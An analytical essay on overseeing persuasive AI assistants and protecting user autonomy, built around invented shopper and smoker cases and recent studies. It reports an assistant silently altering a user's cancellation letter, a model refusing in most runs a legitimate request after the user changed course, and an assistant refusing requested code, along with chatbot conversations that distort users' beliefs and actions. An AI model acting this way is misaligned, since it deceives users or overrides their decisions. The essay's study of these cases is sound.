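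The purpose of a check also matters. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if it is mainly meant to satisfy an insurer. Similarly, a one-day wait before each purchase could help shoppers think, but a shop that imposed the wait only on products that earn it no commission would be using it to sell the products that do.

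Overseers can inform a user, delay a choice, alter a message or block it.

| Intervention | Example | What Ruth can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell her about the commission | Buy the Alto, question the advice or leave | A little time |
| Delay | Hold her order for a day | Confirm or cancel it tomorrow | The chance to buy today |
| Alter | Change the assistant's message before she reads it | Choose, using the edited advice | The original advice, and perhaps any sign that it changed |
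| Block | Stop the assistant from discussing the Alto | Ask elsewhere | This assistant's advice on the Alto, good or bad |

Informing the user leaves her the most options, although it does little if she ignores the notice. Blocking a message is the most restrictive, but she will probably notice it and can complain or go to another shop. Altering a message without telling her can damage her autonomy more than blocking it, even though altering seems milder.

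*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and told an AI assistant to write a letter cancelling it. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the cancellation. When it questioned the decision, asked permission to give its view or openly resisted, only 47% to 61% sent a letter, but every letter they sent cancelled the investment. For another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and three quarters of the group sent it. This group rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision or try to change their mind than participants whose assistant had complied did.

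Participants couldn't edit the letter directly and had no real money at stake, and Yang can't tell how many noticed the change before sending the letter. An overseer editing a chatbot's advice also differs from an assistant rewriting a user's instructions. Still, the result is a good reason to mark any edit that matters. For example, Ruth could read, "We removed a claim about the guarantee because it was false." Tom needs a much stronger reason to change which machine the assistant recommends.

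### A smoker who asks for pressure

Owen has smoked for thirty years. One Sunday he tells a chatbot that he wants to quit and asks it to press him hard. He tells it to bring up his daughter Amy, who worries about his cough, and to accept no excuses. On Wednesday he writes that he has bought a packet of cigarettes. The chatbot replies, "You promised Amy. Do you want to tell her tonight that you gave up after three days?"

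Software flags the reply as an appeal to guilt, and a reviewer has to decide whether to step in. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that support patients, sets out principles that conflict here. Nudges should support the user's own goals, which this message does, but they must not exploit fear or guilt. The paper's example of manipulation is telling patients that they are failing their families if they skip their exercises.

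Owen's prior consent makes a large difference. He knows what the chatbot is doing, chose the method himself and wants help acting on a decision he has already made. In Frankfurt's terms, he is trying to strengthen the desire he wants to be moved by. The same message would be an intrusion if he hadn't asked for this help, but since he did, the reviewer should probably leave it alone.

But his consent has limits. He asked the chatbot to pressure him, not to lie to him, so it shouldn't tell him that one more cigarette will kill him. He also didn't agree to let it use his daughter to sell him a £40 subscription. If he became severely depressed and described himself as worthless, more guilt could be dangerous, and the reviewer should stop the chatbot from making him feel guilty, even though he asked it to.

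Cases where a user withdraws consent are harder. On Friday night Owen writes, "Stop this. I want to smoke." He may have changed his mind, or this may be the craving he wanted help resisting. Botes argues that respecting autonomy means respecting people over time, because their values and circumstances change, but this doesn't settle whether to follow Owen's wishes from Sunday or from Friday.

Holding people to their own rules has some merit. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for it anyway, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. But this is a single public report from a satisfied user, who could easily have got the code elsewhere.

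It seems best for Owen to agree on Sunday how he can withdraw. The chatbot might ask once, "Is this the craving you warned me about?" and stop if he repeats the request. If stopping turns out to be a mistake, he can switch the pressure back on the next morning. A chatbot that ignored his request would have to be confident, with little basis, that it understood his real wishes better than he did.

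Developers can't assume that a model will let users change course. In another of Yang's tests, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a staffing decision with a simulated executive, who then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached together. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. Without the earlier discussion, every model in the comparison, including Claude, wrote the message each time. Reviewers should therefore check how a model responds when a user changes course.

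If Owen is still not smoking a year from now, he may be grateful for even the harshest messages, but if he relapsed in a week he may resent them. His verdict would depend partly on whether the method worked, and it would come too late to guide the reviewer on Wednesday. Such verdicts are more useful for improving the service. The company could show users their old messages after six months, including users who had quit the programme, and ask whether they would agree to them again.

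### Measures that disagree

Researchers can measure autonomy by asking people whether they felt in control, testing whether they know what influenced them, or checking whether they can reverse the choice. They can also tell people everything that influenced them and see whether they stick with the choice. These measures could be applied to Ruth, who buys the Alto without learning about the commission, and to Owen, who throws away his cigarettes after an hour of nagging.

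| Measure | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control | High: the assistant seemed helpful | Low: the chatbot kept pressing him |
| Knowledge of the influence | None | Full: he asked for it |
| Ability to reverse the choice | She can return the machine for 14 days | He can buy another packet |
| Keeps the choice after full disclosure | Yes: she has grown to like the Alto | Yes: he has nothing new to learn |

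Ruth feels freer, but Owen has the better claim to have made his own decision. A company that measured only how much control users feel they have would conclude that Ruth's decision was more her own.

People's sense of autonomy is still worth recording. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on AI literacy, it stayed fairly high in every persuasion scenario. People who felt more autonomous were less likely to have been persuaded, but they may have felt autonomous because they had resisted. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that adapting an assistant to people's context increased its influence, though people didn't rate it as more trustworthy or competent. The paper recommends comparing people's decisions with their initial judgements instead of relying on such ratings.

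People's awareness of an influence is easy to overestimate. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it. Their writing and their opinions afterwards tended to follow the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% noticed it when it didn't. High awareness isn't enough to protect autonomy, since people can know about an influence and still be affected by it.

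The ability to reverse a choice depends on practical details. Ruth's 14 days are of little use if she learns about the commission on day 20. Some choices, such as sending a cruel message to a former partner, can't be reversed.

Checking whether people keep their choice after full disclosure seems to be the most direct test of endorsement, but people may keep a choice simply because they have already made it, as with the sponsored books. Yang's results show why the test needs a comparison group. Of the 45 people who sent the altered letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. That figure alone doesn't show that the assistant had guessed their wishes correctly. Across the whole group with the altered letter, 70% ended up wanting suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant had simply complied. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and the altered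 letter probably changed the minds of others.

A better disclosure test would give another group of shoppers all the facts before they chose. If 60% of uninformed shoppers bought the Alto and kept it after disclosure, but only 30% of fully informed shoppers bought it, the 60% figure would be poor evidence that the assistant had respected shoppers' autonomy.

### What people hand over to Claude

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked for lost autonomy in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

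On one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. If someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, for example, Claude might say yes on little evidence, tell them to put self-protection before the relationship, or write a break-up message that they send unchanged. Each response could change what the person believes, values or does.

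A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

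Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for disempowerment | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A case involving beliefs might count as mild if Claude let a wrong statistic pass, and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. A case involving value judgements would count as moderate if someone regularly asked Claude whether they were a good person, and severe if they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

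The severe rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The moderate rate for actions is about fifty times the severe rate, so if the model rated even a few moderate cases as severe, the severe rate could be much too high. The results also cover only how people used Claude in late 2025.

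Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 of the 1.5 million), people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018% (about 270), they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." These figures are probably underestimates, because many people who regret a message will not return to tell the chatbot.

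Anthropic points out that users mostly asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance. In Ruth's conversations, by contrast, the shop had a hidden aim. A reviewer looking for secret sales instructions would find nothing wrong in these conversations. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that asking for help, or even deferring to someone, isn't necessarily a loss of autonomy. People reasonably follow a doctor's advice, and Owen had good reasons for asking to be pushed.

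### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still believed what the chatbot had told them. Ratings may therefore help detect a problem after someone regrets a choice, but they are least useful while the person is still deceived.

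People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the researchers don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to hand over decisions, which deserves some respect. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone has made an informed choice to rely on Claude or is just pleased that it agreed with them.

This problem affects training as well as measurement. Developers often train models using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then picked the answers that a standard preference model rated highest. This did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or raise it much. The preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but that did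 not make it reliably protect autonomy, so developers would need to train for that directly.

### Paternalism

Overseers who act on such findings may override people who know what they want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, raises two questions without answering them: when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to decide what that good is.

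*SIGMA* (2026) includes the sensible principle that a model should, by default, make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice. If Owen knows the risks and decides he would rather smoke, the chatbot can tell him once that it thinks he is making a mistake. An overseer who made it keep pressing him would be paternalistic. Removing a false claim about the Alto's guarantee is different, because it leaves Ruth's goals alone and gives her better information for pursuing them.

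The objection is strongest against blocking. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that banning warm, personal conversation for everyone removes support that helps some isolated people and drives others to less regulated chatbots. They also object to stricter rules for fixed groups such as older adults, because someone may start to need protection after a divorce, while an active 70-year-old may never need it. They want protection to depend mainly on what is happening in the conversation. They make an exception for children, because a chatbot may shape their expectations of relationships without leaving any sign in the text.

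Emergencies are another exception. Sharma and colleagues accept that immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in an acute crisis. If Owen writes that he wants to die, his earlier request for harsh treatment no longer matters.

### Reviewers' own values

Reviewers' own opinions about matters such as smoking, expensive purchases and relationships can affect which persuasive messages they approve. A reviewer who hates smoking might approve a message that uses guilt to urge a user to quit, but reject an equally guilt-laden one that urges the user to skip a run and rest a bad knee. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for a user's can disempower the user even when the aim is to help, and a reviewer who does this can disempower the user too.

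Prégent and Grinbaum propose that organisations write down criteria for telling legitimate influence from manipulation in each setting, and monitor conversations against them. Written criteria let users and auditors see what reviewers enforce, but the judgement still isn't neutral because someone has to decide how much pressure is too much.

A company could test its reviewers for bias by changing which product a message promotes. It might show half of them a message that uses false urgency to sell the Alto, and the other half the same message selling the Brisk. If reviewers rejected the Alto message much more often, they would be judging the product as well as the tactic. Users should also be able to appeal reviewers' decisions, particularly when a reviewer has blocked something they asked for.

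### Losing persuasion that helps

Strict oversight could also prevent chatbots from correcting dangerous mistakes. Costello and colleagues note that chatbot conversations in their earlier work reduced conspiracy believers' belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for this kind of correction. If overseers judged chatbots by how far they changed people's minds, they would treat those conversations as a serious danger.

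Their newer experiments suggest that a chatbot can do this without hidden aims or emotional pressure. The chatbot was still effective when researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them, roughly halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. An overseer could therefore require honesty and openness and still keep most of the benefit.

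Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that language models could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at this, and later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. An accuracy rule can therefore block much harmful persuasion while still allowing models to debunk conspiracy theories, but reviewers would still need to check for one-sidedness.

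### Dependence on warnings

If Ruth gets used to warnings, she may stop judging advice for herself and treat the absence of a warning as approval. She would then be worse off whenever the detector missed something or she used a shop that had no detector.

Buijsman and colleagues describe a related study from education, in which students gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI tool but did significantly worse once the researchers took it away. The study didn't follow the students over time, so it shows reliance on the tool rather than a permanent loss of skill.

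People can depend on a tool without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars. They can still go where they want. Ruth could likewise rely on software to check guarantees, as long as it was reliable and she could find out when it wasn't working. She has more to lose if she stops asking herself what she needs from a vacuum cleaner, since no detector can answer that for her.

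Designers could reduce the risk that users come to depend on warnings by writing each one so that users learn something they can apply elsewhere. For example, "This assistant has criticised every machine that earns no commission" gives a shopper a pattern to look for in the next shop, which a red triangle would not. Designers could also test whether people who had used the warnings for a month made better or worse choices without them.

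### False reassurance from a human reviewer

A person's involvement alone may make people trust an AI system more. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool, DocBot. One fully automates treatment plans, while doctors at the other review them. Most readers would probably prefer the second.

Suppose an AI called DocBot diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor corrects six of its ten mistakes but overturns eight correct diagnoses. Only 88 patients then get the right diagnosis, though all 100 may feel safer. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. People may assume the doctor can explain, change or take responsibility for the result, even if the doctor can do none of these.

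The research is about acceptance of AI in general, not persuasive chatbots. But a badge reading "Our team reviews conversations" could make Ruth's assistant more persuasive. She might think Tom has checked the advice she is reading, but he reads only one conversation in a hundred, and not until the next day. The badge would then increase the assistant's influence over her, which Tom's job is meant to limit. Researchers could test this by showing the badge to a random half of shoppers.

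This is a reason to describe human oversight accurately, not to abandon it. The shop could tell Ruth, "Staff check 1% of chats after they end. Nobody has checked this one." It could also publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) similarly argues that, for high-risk systems, companies should monitor their overseers' abilities over time. It warns that requiring a human overseer without requiring that person to be competent otherwise produces "compliance theater".

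### Designing for autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues want designers to protect autonomy from the start, so that less depends on a reviewer catching problems later. They divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make good decisions in a particular area, and authenticity, having values of one's own behind those decisions. They wrote mainly about professionals who use AI to help make decisions, but several of their proposals would also suit ordinary users.

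To protect competence, Buijsman and colleagues propose giving people "defeaters", or specific reasons to doubt an AI's output. A defeater can be a warning that a case differs greatly from the system's training data, or evidence for a different conclusion. Their example is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient may be addicted to opioids. It can count painkillers that someone bought for a pet, so doctors would benefit from a note that a prescription came from a vet. Ruth could also benefit from a note that the assistant has recommended a carpet brush to someone with no carpets. Buijsman and colleagues concede that such signals still need testing.

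They also recommend giving people and AI separate tasks, because people who only correct a machine tend to become less attentive and fall out of practice. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. Screening became more sensitive and more efficient than with two radiologists. Ruth could decide for herself how much noise, weight and price matter, and then have the assistant find machines that fit those priorities. This would make it harder for the assistant to change her priorities, though the assistant could still hide the best match.

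When people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI. This suits Tom better than Ruth, who has little chance to practice because she buys a vacuum cleaner only about once a decade. Tom could review a few conversations each week without the automated filter, which would also show whether he could still find problems on his own.

One proposal for protecting authenticity is "positive friction", meaning pauses that make people aware of how their values may be shifting. These pauses matter most in long relationships with a chatbot, because people may find it harder to notice a gradual change in their values than a single bad decision. For example, a companion chatbot might show a user what she once wrote about seeing her friends and ask whether she still feels that way. The company would have to resist using the reminder to keep her talking. The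 experiments on reflective checks had mixed results, and none followed people for months.

Their last and riskiest proposal is for systems that adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the mostly Western values built into many models. A chatbot that adapts too readily may flatter people, and one that relies on outdated information about them may resist when they change, as some models did in Yang's tests. Yang suggests that an assistant should use what it remembers as context but still follow the user's current instruction. Owen's chatbot could remind him on Friday night of what he asked for on Sunday, and then do as he says.
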